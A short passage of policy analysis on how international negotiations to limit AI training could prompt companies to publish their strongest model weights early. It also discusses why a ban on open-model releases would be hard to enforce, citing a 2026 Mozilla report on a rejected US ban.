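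Negotiations could make the problem worse, because a company that expected to lose its right to train might publish its best weights first. Governments could ban new releases while they negotiated the rest of the agreement. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would also have to bind every developer with a strong model, since a single release by any of them would make such a model public.
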